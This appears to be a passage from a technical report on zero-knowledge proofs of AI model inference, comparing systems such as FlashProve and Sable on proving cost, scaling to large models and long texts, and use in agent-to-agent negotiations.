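Neither system is designed for a model that reasons privately before it answers. A Sable proof covers a known sequence of tokens, so the buyer would have to see the seller's reasoning as well as the reply. Song has worked on this problem with a much smaller model, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. In one test, the proof covered a reply and 116 tokens of reasoning hidden from the verifier.

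To combine zero knowledge with a full reply, Song's first version committed to an additional 2.36 billion numbers for its lookups alone. The opened values took up 149.8 MB, more than Sable's entire proof for a model some 50 times as large. Song has since replaced the extra commitments with trees of fractions like those in Sable, masked to hide the values. In a test of the new commitment method alone, the prover committed to 134 million numbers and opened them in 12.5 seconds, with a proof of 1.4 MB. Song's fast verifier can't yet check the full-reply proofs, which need a slower one written in Python.

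### What the machine-checked proofs guarantee

A buyer also needs some reason to believe that the checking program has no flaws. One missing bound was enough to let Solberg's forged normalization pass. FlashProve tries to rule out such errors with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. It proves that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, and that it is complete, meaning that a verifier always accepts an honest proof.

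The release contains two verifiers, according to Help Net Security. One is a slow reference version written in Lean, with a theorem establishing that it accepts only statements the soundness result covers. The other is written in C++ for daily use and has no such theorem. The two always agreed on the developers' test proofs, but a forger would look for a kind of proof that the tests left out. In a negotiation, the buyer could act on the fast verifier's result and then run the Lean version before signing.

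The developers have partly covered the verifier with machine-checked proofs, but the prover has no formal guarantee. A mistake in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, so the buyer is safe from it. But if the prover drew its random numbers badly or used one twice, its proofs could pass every check and still reveal the seller's weights. Someone has to audit the prover's code by hand to check that it keeps the weights secret.

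What a theorem states can also differ from what people take it to mean. The developers describe the system in a paper, in Lean and in the running code, but they don't promise that all three agree. A person has to read the Lean statements and decide whether they express the right thing, and the developers supply an interactive viewer to help. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition, but not that the definition includes everything a buyer cares about. For example, FlashProve can accept a shortened reply as complete without violating any theorem, because the proven statement doesn't specify where the reply should end.

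The theorems also don't cover the timing leak that Anthropic warns about, because zero knowledge concerns only the contents of the messages, and the current version doesn't address it. In the measurements, a full batch took between 221 and 226 seconds. The variation may have ordinary causes, such as the card's temperature, but a cautious seller could hide it by releasing every batch at 230 seconds. A lone request would need its own fixed delay, which would reduce the speed that makes it attractive.

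Sable has no machine-checked proof of security. Solberg gives the security argument on paper, tests the program against forgeries, and lists a formal proof as future work. The prover, the verifier and the measurement scripts are public under an open license, so others can repeat the measurements on the same type of card.

FlashProve's code is public too, but repeating the tests requires downloading Maverick's weights separately and accepting Meta's license. According to Ticong, the system is described in its repository as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services. A company that adopted it would therefore have to find and fix any faults itself. It would also have to adapt the prover to its own model, which would have to be a mixture of experts.

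### VerInf and Attestable

FlashProve's closest predecessor appears to be VerInf. According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's technical report, VerInf takes 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model, or more than 51 seconds per token. That is about 5,700 times slower than FlashProve in batches of 24, and about 900 times slower for a customer waiting for a single proof. The second ratio is the one that matters to a negotiator, because the first would overstate the improvement in waiting time by a factor of six. The VerInf figure cited here was reported by the developers of a competing system, so a buyer should look for VerInf's own measurements, and the hardware used, before relying on either ratio.

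A claim by the startup Attestable is harder to assess. According to Infobae's account of the same report, the company says it reaches 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model, but it had not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that Attestable launched with $20 million in seed funding, saying it had solved a problem others considered impossible. The company describes its benchmarks as alpha results on a single H100. It says its 16,000-token window and its use of integer arithmetic for the matrix products are temporary limits.

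This is about half to two thirds of FlashProve's speed in batches on the same type of GPU. The comparison means little without the size of the model, because 77 tokens per second would be remarkable for 400 billion parameters but much less so for 8 billion. The waiting time also depends on how many tokens the prover collects before it starts. If the prover reaches 53 to 77 tokens per second on a single text, a text that filled the window would take between three and a half and just over five minutes.

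The missing code is the more serious problem for a buyer. A proof of inference is supposed to remove the need to take a company's word, but it does so only if the buyer can run the verifier and have an expert examine it. Until outsiders can do both, Attestable's customers have to trust the company about its mathematics.

### Proofs of training

None of these systems shows how a model got its weights. A buyer might want to know, for example, that the seller trained its agent on a stated set of contracts and added nothing afterward. *zkLLMPoT* addresses this kind of question with proofs of training, which show that committed weights resulted from a stated training procedure.

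*zkLLMPoT* calculates its total times by measuring separate operations, such as a matrix product or a softmax, and adding up as many of each as a training run would need. It does not time a complete proof, so its totals can miss the time spent moving data, waiting for memory and connecting the parts. Solberg's experience suggests how far off such an estimate can be, since the finished Sable prover took almost 2.5 times as long as the cost model had predicted.

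Training also processes far more text than inference. At FlashProve's batch speed, proving a single pass over a trillion tokens, a modest amount for training a large language model, would take one H100 about 285 years. That covers only the computation of the model's outputs. Training also computes how each weight should change, which takes more work. If a seller adjusts a finished model with ten million tokens of its own contracts, proving a single pass over them would take about 25 hours at the same speed. A proof of that adjustment is a more realistic request, provided the buyer accepts the original model without a proof of its training.

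## Comparing published figures and measuring how fast costs fall

FlashProve takes about 223 seconds to prove a full batch, and Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove one text. The two times can't be compared directly, because FlashProve's batch holds 24,576 tokens that use about 16 billion parameters each, while Sable's text holds 4,096 tokens that use 32.5 billion each. Dividing the time by the amount of work puts both on one scale:

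cost = proving time in seconds ÷ (active parameters in billions × tokens in thousands)

For FlashProve this gives 223 ÷ (16.15 × 24.576) = 0.56, and for Sable 92.5 ÷ (32.5 × 4.096) = 0.69. Solberg uses picoseconds per parameter per token, which gives the same numbers.

The token count includes the prompt, the answer and every text in the batch. The parameter count covers only active parameters. Counting all 400.7 billion of Maverick's parameters would lower FlashProve's cost to 0.02, although each token uses only a twenty-fifth of them. The formula doesn't correct for hardware, text length, batch size or zero knowledge, so the table lists these beside each result.

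| System and model | Active parameters | Texts × tokens | Proving time | Cost | Hardware | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInf, Llama 4 Maverick | 16.15 billion | 1,000 in total | 14.3 hours | about 3,200 | not given | not given |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | 13.0 billion | 1 × 2,048 | 803 s | 30.2 | A100 | yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16.15 billion | 1 × 1,024 | 58.8 s | 3.6 | H100 | yes |
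| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16.15 billion | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 | H100 | yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 1 × 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 | RTX PRO 6000 | no |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4 × 4,096 | 253 s | 0.48 | RTX PRO 6000 | no |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 1 × 16,384 | 398 s | 0.75 | RTX PRO 6000 | no |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 1 × 4,096 | 84.7 s | 6.3 | RTX PRO 6000 | no |

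The VerInf row relies on Infobae's account of Anthropic's report. For zkLLM, the measured time of 803 seconds gives a cost of 30.2, while the headline claim of "under 15 minutes" gives only an upper bound of 34.

The scale is most reliable for comparing jobs of similar size. For texts of 2,048 tokens, the times Sun and colleagues report give zkLLM a cost of 27 on OPT-13B and 289 on OPT-125M, a model about a hundred times smaller. Qu and colleagues' run of zkLLM on GPT-2 had a cost of about 4,000, assuming their text had 32 tokens. The same program's cost can therefore vary widely depending on how much work its fixed overhead is spread over.

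The last row of the table has a similar explanation. Sable's cost is nine times as high for Qwen3-30B-A3B as for Qwen2.5-32B at the same text length because a text of 4,096 tokens uses nearly all the experts. Dividing by all 30.5 billion parameters gives 0.68, almost the same as for the dense model. A seller who wants to prove one text at a time with a mixture-of-experts model should expect a cost closer to 3.6 or 6.3 than to 0.56.

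Some claims don't contain enough information to calculate a cost. Attestable's speed of 53 to 77 tokens per second can't be converted to a cost without the model's size. Solberg leaves zkGPT out of the comparison because the zkGPT paper doesn't state the number of tokens. Song's abstract gives the time to check an 8 MiB proof, 10.1 milliseconds, but checking can be fast even when proving takes hours.

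### Where comparisons go wrong

A figure measured on a batch doesn't predict how long a customer waits. FlashProve's batch figure of 0.56 implies nine seconds for a request that takes about a minute even when proved alone, so the single-request row is the right one for anyone who needs one proof.

Differences in hardware can produce even larger errors. noze discusses Attestable's speed on an H100 GPU together with zkPyTorch's 150 seconds per token on one processor core. At 53 tokens per second, Attestable appears about 8,000 times faster. Polyhedra, a company that builds proof systems, published timings of the same calculation on both kinds of hardware, which help estimate how much of that difference a GPU could explain. According to The Block's *Polyhedra Sets Sights on Ethereum Roadmap & ZKML*, a sumcheck over 134 million gates, the single steps of a circuit, took 15.08 seconds on one thread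 of an Intel Xeon processor and 0.0164 seconds on an H100, a factor of 919. In a larger field the factor was 2,622. If these ratios carry over, the change of hardware accounts for most of the 8,000-fold difference, leaving a factor of three to nine for better methods and any difference in model size.

Leaving out setup matters most to a buyer or seller who needs few proofs. Including the 986 seconds for zkLLM's weight commitment raises the cost of a first proof from 30 to 67. On a machine that has never run Sable, compilation lengthens the first proof to 1,530 seconds and raises its cost from 0.69 to 11.5. FlashProve's commitment takes 2,324 seconds, which is negligible per request when spread over 16 million requests. But a seller who proves only a hundred requests before retraining the model has to add 23 seconds to each, which is 40% of the time for a single request.

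Extrapolating from one layer is fairly safe if the other layers are the same. Solberg profiled proofs of only eight layers and found that each layer took about 1.57 seconds at 4,096 tokens. Multiplying by 64 gives 100 seconds, within 9% of the measured time for the full model. Wang's projection for GPT-2 is less reliable because it also scales up the width of each layer and moves part of the work from a CPU to a GPU. Times measured on shorter texts also can't predict when a longer text will exceed the GPU's memory, as happened when Solberg tried 32,768 tokens with only four layers.

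A slow baseline makes overhead figures smaller. On the blog of Succinct, a company that develops proof systems, Rothblum reports that a prover called Flock takes about 170 times as long to prove the hash function SHA-256 as a computer takes to calculate it. Rothblum adds that the ordinary calculation didn't use the special SHA-256 instructions in Apple's processors and handled only one hash at a time. A faster baseline would raise the factor without any change to the prover.

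With a language model, a long reply to a single user has the same effect. Solberg's overhead of 50 is for a text of 4,096 tokens in which the model wrote only the last 16. If it had written the last 1,000 instead, generating the text would take about 38 seconds at 37.4 milliseconds per token. According to Solberg, the proving time depends on the total length and hardly at all on how much of it the model wrote, so the proof would still take about 92 seconds and the overhead would be 2.4. That figure would be accurate for a seller whose GPU serves one agent at a time, but too low for a company whose GPUs answer dozens of users at once, since each answer then takes up much less of a GPU's time.

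### How fast the cost has fallen

Sun and colleagues released zkLLM in April 2024, about 31 months before FlashProve and Sable. Solberg estimates that proving time per parameter and token fell by a factor of 40 to 64 from zkLLM to Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. That is a four- to fivefold reduction each year, or a halving every five to six months. The rate depends heavily on which November 2026 result is used as the end point.

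| End point | Improvement over zkLLM | Factor per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, four texts | 64 | 5.0 | 5.2 months |
| FlashProve, 24 requests | 54 | 4.7 | 5.4 months |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, one text of 4,096 tokens | 43 | 4.3 | 5.7 months |
| FlashProve, one request | 8.5 | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B, one text of 4,096 tokens | 4.8 | 1.8 | 14 months |

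The fourth row is the closest match for a seller who has a secret model and needs a single proof. It compares two systems that hide the weights, each proving one text. The improvement is much smaller than in a full batch because moving and processing a large model takes a fixed amount of work. FlashProve's text is also half as long as zkLLM's, so FlashProve spreads that work over fewer tokens.

A trend should start from the best result available at the time, which by this measure was zkLLM's. Its cost was already about 100 times lower than VerInf's, although on a smaller and simpler model. Starting from VerInf would make progress look far faster.

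Overhead, the ratio of proving time to ordinary inference time, gives a second estimate. Differences in hardware partly cancel in this ratio because the prover and the ordinary model run on similar cards. Llama-2-13B does roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 53 trillion for 2,048 tokens. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so ordinary inference would take about 0.17 seconds at full speed and 0.34 at half speed. zkLLM's 803 seconds are between 2,400 and 4,700 times as long. This is consistent with Anchuri and colleagues' statement that cryptographic proofs typically have an overhead of 1,000 or more.

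Sable's overhead compared with SGLang is about 90, which is 26 to 52 times lower. That would mean the overhead halved every five and a half to six and a half months, close to the first estimate. The agreement is some evidence that newer cards don't explain most of the improvement. But both estimates use the same two points in time, so they can't show whether costs fell steadily or in one jump.

The newer systems prove faster than zkLLM, but they give the buyer much larger proofs that take longer to check, and their conversion to integers loses more accuracy.

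### Where the savings came from

No published test isolates the effect of each difference between zkLLM and the newer systems. The available measurements cover parts of the process, and some come from other provers.

According to Solberg, the card that ran Sable has 3.5 times as many processing cores as zkLLM's A100, and they run at a higher clock speed. That doesn't make every step 3.5 times faster. Sable's largest lookup rounds already use 83% to 88% of the card's memory bandwidth, so they spend much of their time waiting for data, and extra cores would help little.

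Part of the improvement from zkLLM to Sable may also come from testing a larger model. zkLLM's cost fell by about a third between OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be about 1.7 times lower on a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B than on OPT-13B.

Polyhedra's timings include the same sumcheck in two fields, one built on a 31-bit prime and the other on a prime of about 254 bits, similar in size to zkLLM's. The small field was about seven times faster on the H100, less than twice as fast on an Nvidia 4090 gaming card, and 20 times faster on one CPU thread. These figures come from the company's own promotional material and cover only sumcheck. They suggest that the speedup from a small field depends so much on the hardware that a factor measured on one device shouldn't be applied to another.

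Hash-based commitments avoid the elliptic-curve arithmetic that zkLLM needs for every committed number. The closest comparison is the one-time commitment to the weights, which is hiding in both zkLLM and FlashProve. zkLLM committed to 13 billion weights in 986 seconds, or about 13 million per second. FlashProve committed to 400.7 billion in 2,324 seconds, or about 172 million per second, which is 13 times as fast. Some of this speedup comes from FlashProve's newer GPU, and its weights have only 4 bits each, which may also have helped. The speedup doesn't apply directly to the time for each proof, but each proof also commits to the trace, and hashing should help there too.

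Better lookup methods reduce how much data the prover has to commit to. zkLLM commits to an extra number for each lookup, while Sable proves the sum of fractions without committing to the fractions. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups and commits to 83 billion numbers from the trace. With zkLLM's method, it would also commit to a fraction for each lookup. Each fraction would lie in the larger field and take up as much room as four ordinary numbers, bringing the total to more than 500 billion. Nobody has measured how much time Sable's method saves, but a sixfold increase in committed data would be a serious burden for a prover already short of memory.

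GPU engineering is the best-documented cause, because Solberg timed the prover before and after each major change. An early version took about 23 seconds for eight layers, which implies roughly 180 seconds for the full model. The final version takes 92.5 seconds, so engineering made Sable about twice as fast. The largest gain came from removing points where the GPU had to wait for the main processor, which cut the eight-layer time from 23 seconds to 16. Replaying recorded GPU instructions cut the full model's time by another 20%. Later, Solberg stopped the prover from rebuilding the trace two extra times at the end of the proof, which cut the time by about 8%.

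These factors can't simply be multiplied, because each speeds up only some of the work. Multiplying 3.5 for hardware, seven for the field and two for engineering gives 49, enough to explain the whole improvement before counting commitments or lookups. Sable also saves work by not hiding the weights, but Sun and colleagues describe that work as negligible for sumcheck, and FlashProve reaches a figure similar to Sable's while hiding them.

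According to ENTER.CO's *FlashProve*, a news article on the release, Anthropic says its own model, Claude, produced FlashProve's improvements by finding new ways to apply tools from the cryptographic literature. Ticong describes a smaller role, in which Claude helped optimize the verification software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the larger claim. If that claim is accurate, finding improvements no longer depends only on the few people who know both cryptography and GPU programming, which would be a reason to expect faster progress than in the past. But the claim comes without a comparison of FlashProve before and after Claude's changes, so it can't be used to calculate how fast costs are falling.

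### How long the decline can last

If the overhead keeps halving every five to six months, it would fall from 50 to 1 in 28 to 34 months, or from 90 to 1 in 32 to 39 months. Proving would then take no longer than inference by about the end of 2029. The overhead could not fall below 1, because the prover has to run the model to get the trace. Sable runs the model twice to save memory, so its minimum would be 2.

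This limit applies when the baseline also processes the text in a single pass. Proving a long reply could become faster than generating it token by token, even though proving could never take less computation than one pass over the text.

Sable's design would reach its limit at an overhead well above 1. At 16,384 tokens, adding redundancy to the committed data takes 298 milliseconds per layer, and hashing the result takes another 71. That adds up to almost 24 seconds for all 64 layers, while the model takes 9.6 seconds to process the same text. The prover does this work twice, but even doing it once, without any sumchecks or lookups, would take about two and a half times as long as inference.

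Solberg's cost model, made before the prover existed, gives a more realistic estimate of how far better engineering could reduce the overhead. It assumes that every operation runs at the speed the GPU should be able to reach. For 4,096 tokens it predicts 37.7 seconds, or 29 to 44 seconds under different hardware assumptions. A prover that took 37.7 seconds would have an overhead of about 20. At the past rate, the overhead would fall from 50 to 20 in only seven or eight months, and any further progress would have to come from new methods or different hardware.

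Even that may be hard to achieve. Solberg abandoned several other optimizations that brought no gain, including one that slowed a step by almost a third. Solberg also compared three of Sable's main routines with a library from another proof system and concluded that no library tested would make the whole prover faster. Faster GPUs don't necessarily lower the overhead either, because they also speed up the model. If chipmakers focus mainly on the low-precision matrix products that models use, inference could speed up more than proving, and the overhead could rise even as proofs became faster.

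New methods still appear. Rothblum reports that Flock proves more than 660,000 basic steps of the BLAKE3 hash function per second on ten processor cores. At that speed, the 4.2 million steps in Sable's verifier would take about 6.4 seconds, not much longer than the 5.5 seconds Solberg estimates for a large GPU. Flock could speed up recursion but not the main proof, because the recursive proof is a separate step that runs afterward and adds to the total time.

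Anchuri and colleagues argue that proofs of inference must add almost no overhead to be useful, because models make so many predictions so quickly. They consider full cryptographic proofs infeasible for now. Their standard is reasonable for a company that wants to prove every reply, and even the optimistic trend wouldn't meet it before the end of 2029. A seller who needs to prove one refusal can accept a much higher overhead if the buyer is willing to wait. The slower trend is the better guide to how long that wait will be. If the time for a single FlashProve request keeps halving every ten months, it will fall from 59 seconds to about 26 seconds by November 2027. At the rate for full batches, it would fall to about 13 seconds.

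## Estimating the cost for a frontier model

FlashProve's 400-billion-parameter test model is the largest that any of these systems has proved, and the tests stopped at texts of 1,024 tokens. A seller whose agent runs on a bigger model or reads a full contract before answering has to extrapolate from these results. Proving time depends on the model's size, the length of the text and the amount of reasoning, and it grows faster with text length than with model size.

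### Model size

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with open weights and 1.05 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 52 billion. In full batches, FlashProve needs 0.56 seconds per thousand tokens for every billion active parameters. At 52 billion, it would need 29 seconds per thousand tokens, which is about 34 tokens per second on one H100. A batch of 24 requests would take 12 minutes instead of just under four.

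FlashProve takes 59 seconds for a single request. About 52 of those seem to be fixed work, mostly on the weights as a whole, and the other seven depend on the request. Mistral Large 4 has 2.6 times as many total parameters as Maverick and 3.2 times as many active ones. Scaling the fixed part by the first ratio and the rest by the second gives 136 + 23 seconds for Mistral Large 4, or about two minutes and 40 seconds.

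Memory and setup time depend on the model's total size. At 4 bits per weight, the weights would take up 525 GB. For Maverick, FlashProve uses 60 to 90 GB of host memory beyond the weights. The new model would therefore need about 600 GB if that extra stayed the same, and 680 to 760 GB if it grew in proportion to the weights. The one-time weight commitment would take about 1.7 hours, compared with 39 minutes for Maverick.

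At $2.50 an hour for the H100, proving a million tokens in full batches would cost about $20. Mistral AI charges $2.10 for a million output tokens and 70 cents for a million input tokens, so the proof would cost about ten times as much as generating the text and 29 times as much as processing it as input. The gap is wider for an agent that sends the whole negotiation history with every message, because Mistral AI charges only 7 cents per million tokens for input its servers have already processed, while Sable's prover processes the whole text again for each proof.

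All of these figures for Mistral Large 4 are extrapolations, and the number of active parameters is an imperfect guide to proving time. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B are about the same size, but Solberg's prover took 1.3 times as long for Qwen3-32B with one text of 4,096 tokens and 1.9 times as long with four. Qwen3-32B has 64 attention heads per layer instead of 40 and an extra normalization step, which explains part of the difference. Solberg could not find the cause of the rest. If Mistral Large 4 also took 1.9 times as long as expected, the estimate would fall from 34 tokens per second to 18.

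The estimate depends even more on which published result it starts from. Sable took 182 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and scaling that result by active parameters gives only about six tokens per second for Mistral Large 4. FlashProve's result is probably the better guide, because Mistral Large 4 uses 5% of its parameters for each token, close to Maverick's 4%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 11%.

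### Length of the text

FlashProve's short window says little about long texts, but two of Sable's measurements allow an estimate. Solberg proved 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B as four separate texts in 253 seconds and as a single text in 398. Let *L* be the time for work that grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and *Q* the time for work on pairs of tokens in the single text. The four shorter texts contain a quarter as many pairs, so

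*L* + *Q*/4 = 253 and *L* + *Q* = 398.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *Q* ≈ 193 seconds, which leaves 205 seconds for *L*. Each doubling of the text doubles *L* and quadruples *Q*. Only the first row of the table was measured.

| Tokens in one text | Linear part | Quadratic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 205 s | 193 s | 6.6 minutes |
| 32,768 | 410 s | 770 s | 20 minutes |
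| 131,072 | 1,640 s | 12,300 s | 3.9 hours |
| 1,048,576 | 13,100 s | 788,000 s | 9.3 days |

The last row corresponds to the context of one million tokens that Mistral AI advertises, although the times are for the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B.

In a third measurement, the prover took 92.5 seconds for a single text of 4,096 tokens, but the formula predicts 63. The formula has no term for work that doesn't depend on length, such as processing the weights and the lookup tables. With a fixed 39 seconds added and *L* reduced to 166, the formula matches all three measurements. The estimate for 131,072 tokens then falls only from 3.9 to 3.8 hours, so the omission matters mainly for short texts.

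The same calculation gives 2.3 hours for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 5.3 hours for Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B figure is especially uncertain because Solberg's three runs with four texts varied from 462 to 512 seconds for no known reason.

A more basic problem is that the present prover would run out of memory long before 131,072 tokens. It holds one layer's trace at a time, which is about 38 GB for 16,384 tokens. Splitting the trace's size into linear and quadratic parts, as with the time, gives about 120 GB for 32,768 tokens. The GPU has 96 GB, and a test with 32,768 tokens did run out of memory while building its first trace. At 131,072 tokens, a single layer would need about 1.6 TB. The prover would have to divide each layer's attention into pieces and move them on and off the GPU, and the 3.9 hours include no time for that.

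The integer model might also become less accurate on long texts. Solberg measured perplexity on passages of 2,048 tokens. Sable's softmax ignores any token with less than 1/2,048 of the top token's weight, which does little harm in a short passage. In a text of 131,072 tokens, the ignored weights could in the worst case add up to 64 times the top token's weight. Someone would have to test the integer model on long documents before a buyer could rely on its answer about a clause in the middle of a contract.

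Some models avoid much of the quadratic work by having most layers attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. Solberg notes that this would remove most of the attention scores from the proof. If three quarters of Qwen2.5-32B's layers attended only to the last 4,096 tokens, the estimate for 131,072 tokens would fall from 3.9 hours to about 1.5 hours. But that would be a different model, so a seller can't make this change just to speed up the proof.

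Combining the estimates for size and length gives a less certain result. For Mistral Large 4 and a text of 131,072 tokens, FlashProve's rate gives 64 minutes and Sable's quadratic part, which covers attention, adds 3.4 hours, or about four and a half hours in total. This total combines figures from two provers on two kinds of GPU, and the attention part leaves out the time needed to hide the weights. It also assumes that the model computes as many attention scores for each pair of tokens as Qwen2.5-32B, which has 40 heads in each of 64 layers. If it computes twice as many, the total would be nearly eight hours.

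### Reasoning tokens

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and the provider often hides it from the customer. The reply depends on this reasoning, so the prover has to process its tokens like any others. The number of reasoning tokens varies with the model, its settings and the question, so no single figure is typical. But Song lists reasoning-token counts among the usage data that commercial interfaces return with each reply, so a seller can look up the figures for its own agent.

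If the prompt and visible reply take up 4,096 tokens and the model also writes 12,288 tokens of reasoning, the proof must cover 16,384 tokens. For Qwen2.5-32B, this raises Sable's measured proving time from 92.5 to 398 seconds. For Mistral Large 4 at the batch rate, every 10,000 reasoning tokens would add about five minutes of GPU time, plus time for attention, which grows with the length of the text.

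Long-running agents can produce far more. SiliconANGLE reports that an internal Anthropic model generated 6 billion tokens in 11 days while several dozen agents formalized Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At 34 tokens per second, one H100 would take more than five and a half years to prove all of that output, and keeping pace with the agents would take about 185 H100s. This is an extreme case, and the model's size isn't public.

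Hiding the reasoning also creates a new way to cheat. If the proof checks only the final answer, the seller can insert reasoning that the model didn't write, such as "The buyer will pay more, so I must refuse", and then prove that the model answers "no" after reading it. So the proof must show that the model wrote each reasoning token under the agreed rule for choosing tokens. FlashProve's default check doesn't do this, and Sable's does so only if the buyer sees the reasoning.

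The seller could instead turn reasoning off and prove a direct yes or no. This is much cheaper, but it only shows how the model answers without reasoning. If the agent reasons during the negotiation, it might answer the same question differently.

### What better engineering could add

Longer texts, random sampling with hidden weights, and proofs spread over many GPUs all require new software, but the basic claim to the buyer is still that the committed model produced this output.

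For long texts, the main task is to reduce the memory that attention needs. Song's design, which checks random parts of a computation, also faces this problem. Song estimates that a straightforward version would have to commit to about half a trillion numbers and need about 24 TB of memory for a text of 4,096 tokens, even with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. Song proposes committing once to the stored attention data for the whole text and reusing that commitment for every check, which would reduce the total to about 3.4 billion numbers at 4,096 tokens and 5.2 to 6.6 billion at 32,768. These savings are still estimates, because Song's measured proof of a full reply covered a text of only 152 tokens.

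Random sampling adds almost nothing to the arithmetic; in Solberg's test, it added 304 lookups to a proof with 108 billion. Combining it with zero knowledge at this scale is harder, because Sable includes sampling and FlashProve hides the weights, but neither does both. Solberg says the techniques needed to hide Sable's data are standard, but that combining them with a prover that processes the model one layer at a time would need its own security analysis.

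Using many GPUs would shorten the proving time without lowering the cost. At $2.50 an hour, 3.9 hours on Sable's card costs about $10. If 64 cards could share the work perfectly, the proof would take less than four minutes and still cost about $10. Real systems never divide work perfectly, and each card would still need a way to handle attention data too large for its memory.

With Wang's separate layer proofs, a 12-layer model could use 14 machines at once, one for each layer and one each for the input and output steps. Sable's proof is harder to divide because the proof of each layer starts from claims produced by the layer after it. Its designer could adopt separate layer proofs or split each layer among several GPUs. Splitting layers would require the GPUs to combine their results before each random question. A proof for 16,384 tokens has 825,000 questions, so an exchange of 20 microseconds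 for each would add about 17 seconds. That delay is tolerable within one server, but it would be much longer between distant machines.

### What would change the statement

Other features of commercial systems, such as secret prompts, change what a proof has to show, so supporting them takes more than a faster prover. The seller's price limit may well be in its instructions to the agent rather than in the weights, and the seller won't want to reveal those instructions. But if the proof allows any hidden prompt, the seller can insert "refuse every offer" and prove that the model refused. Song's design includes the hidden prompt in the published model commitment, so changing the prompt changes the commitment. An evaluator's report would then have to cover the prompt as well as the weights.

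FlashProve reveals the number and width of a model's layers to the verifier, which the owner of a closed model may want to keep secret. To hide them, the prover can pad every proof to a public maximum size. If that maximum were 100 billion active parameters, a model with 52 billion would cost almost twice as much to prove. The proof would also show only that some model within the size limits produced the output, rather than one with a known architecture. Song uses size limits of this kind, but its current version still reveals the rough dimensions of a dense model and does not yet hide which type of architecture a model uses.

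Song has combined hidden weights, hidden reasoning and random sampling in one working proof, but proving was very slow, even for a small model. Proving 152 tokens from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 65 minutes on a gaming card. A later version with about half as many random checks took 7.5 minutes on a faster card. Both proofs check only random parts of the computation.

Images require new software and a broader statement to prove. Mistral Large 4 has a separate vision encoder with 1.6 billion parameters, which is small next to the 52 billion that each token uses, but someone would still have to convert it to integers and test its accuracy. Before a picture reaches the encoder, other software decodes and resizes it, and a small change there can alter the model's input. The statement must therefore specify the original file and the exact version of that software, as Song's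 design does. Even then, a proof about a photograph of damaged goods does not show that the photograph is genuine.

Tool calls have the same weakness. A seller's agent might query a cost database, read that each unit costs 39.50 euros to make, and refuse an offer of 39. A proof can show that the model refuses after reading that number, but not that the number is correct. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool results from its guarantee. The buyer would need separate evidence, such as a signed record from a database that the seller doesn't control.

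## Fitting a proof into a negotiation between AI agents

A proof is worth making in a negotiation if the seller gains more from being believed than it loses through the delay and the computing expense. The computing expense is small, since a FlashProve proof costs about four cents on an H100 rented at $2.50 an hour. How much the seller loses through the delay depends on the deal.

### What waiting costs

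Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) describes two people who take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, the total gain that a deal would bring them. Each rejected offer delays the deal, and the surplus shrinks during the delay. In a common version of the model, a surplus *S* is worth *S*e^(−*rt*) after a time *t*, where *r* is the rate of loss. At a loss of 1% an hour, *r* is about 0.01 per hour, so a $10,000 surplus shrinks by about $2.20 in 80 seconds.

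If both sides know each other's position, they agree immediately. Suppose a share *δ* of the surplus survives each round, and whoever makes an offer can secure a share *x* of what remains. Someone who rejects an offer makes the next one and can expect *x* a round later, which is worth *δx* now. The proposer therefore offers *δx*, which the other side accepts, and keeps the rest. This gives *x* = 1 − *δx*, or *x* = 1/(1 + *δ*). With short rounds, *δ* is close to 1 and the split is nearly even.

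The buyer of the supply contract doesn't know whether the seller's limit is 40 euros or 35. Without a proof, a seller with the higher limit can show it by holding out. If the buyer offers 38 euros now or 41 later, a seller with a limit of 35 gains 3 euros by accepting now and 6 by waiting. It will therefore also hold out unless the delay is long enough to halve the value of the surplus, which takes about 69 hours if delay reduces it by 1% an hour. A proof that the model refuses 39 euros would distinguish the two sellers for about 0.02% of the surplus.

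The same model gives a test for whether a proof is worth the wait. Let *V* be the seller's share of the surplus, *c* the computing cost, and *p* the probability that the talks collapse without a proof but succeed with one. The proof pays if

*V*e^(−*rt*) − *c* > (1 − *p*)*V*.

If the seller expects half of the $10,000, an 80-second delay costs it about $1.10, and the GPU time adds four cents. The proof is then worth its cost if it saves more than one deal in about 4,300. If the seller has to keep the machine ready all day for a single negotiation, at about $20, the proof has to save one deal in 240.

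### How long a fresh proof takes

The table adds up the steps for a buyer with a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Merbaum and colleagues cite the proving and checking times used for FlashProve, and Solberg measured those for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. All checks run on a single processor core or thread.

| Step | FlashProve, 1,024 tokens | Sable, 4,096 tokens | Sable, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
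| Proving | 58.8 s | 92.5 s | 398 s |
| Sending | 1.5 s | 11 s | 29 s |
| Checking | 21 s | 19 s | 40 s |
| One proof | 81 s | 2 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
| Ten proofs in sequence | 13.5 minutes | 20 minutes | 78 minutes |

The last row applies when the buyer wants to check each answer before asking the next question. Extra GPUs don't help in that case, because the seller can't start on a question it hasn't received.

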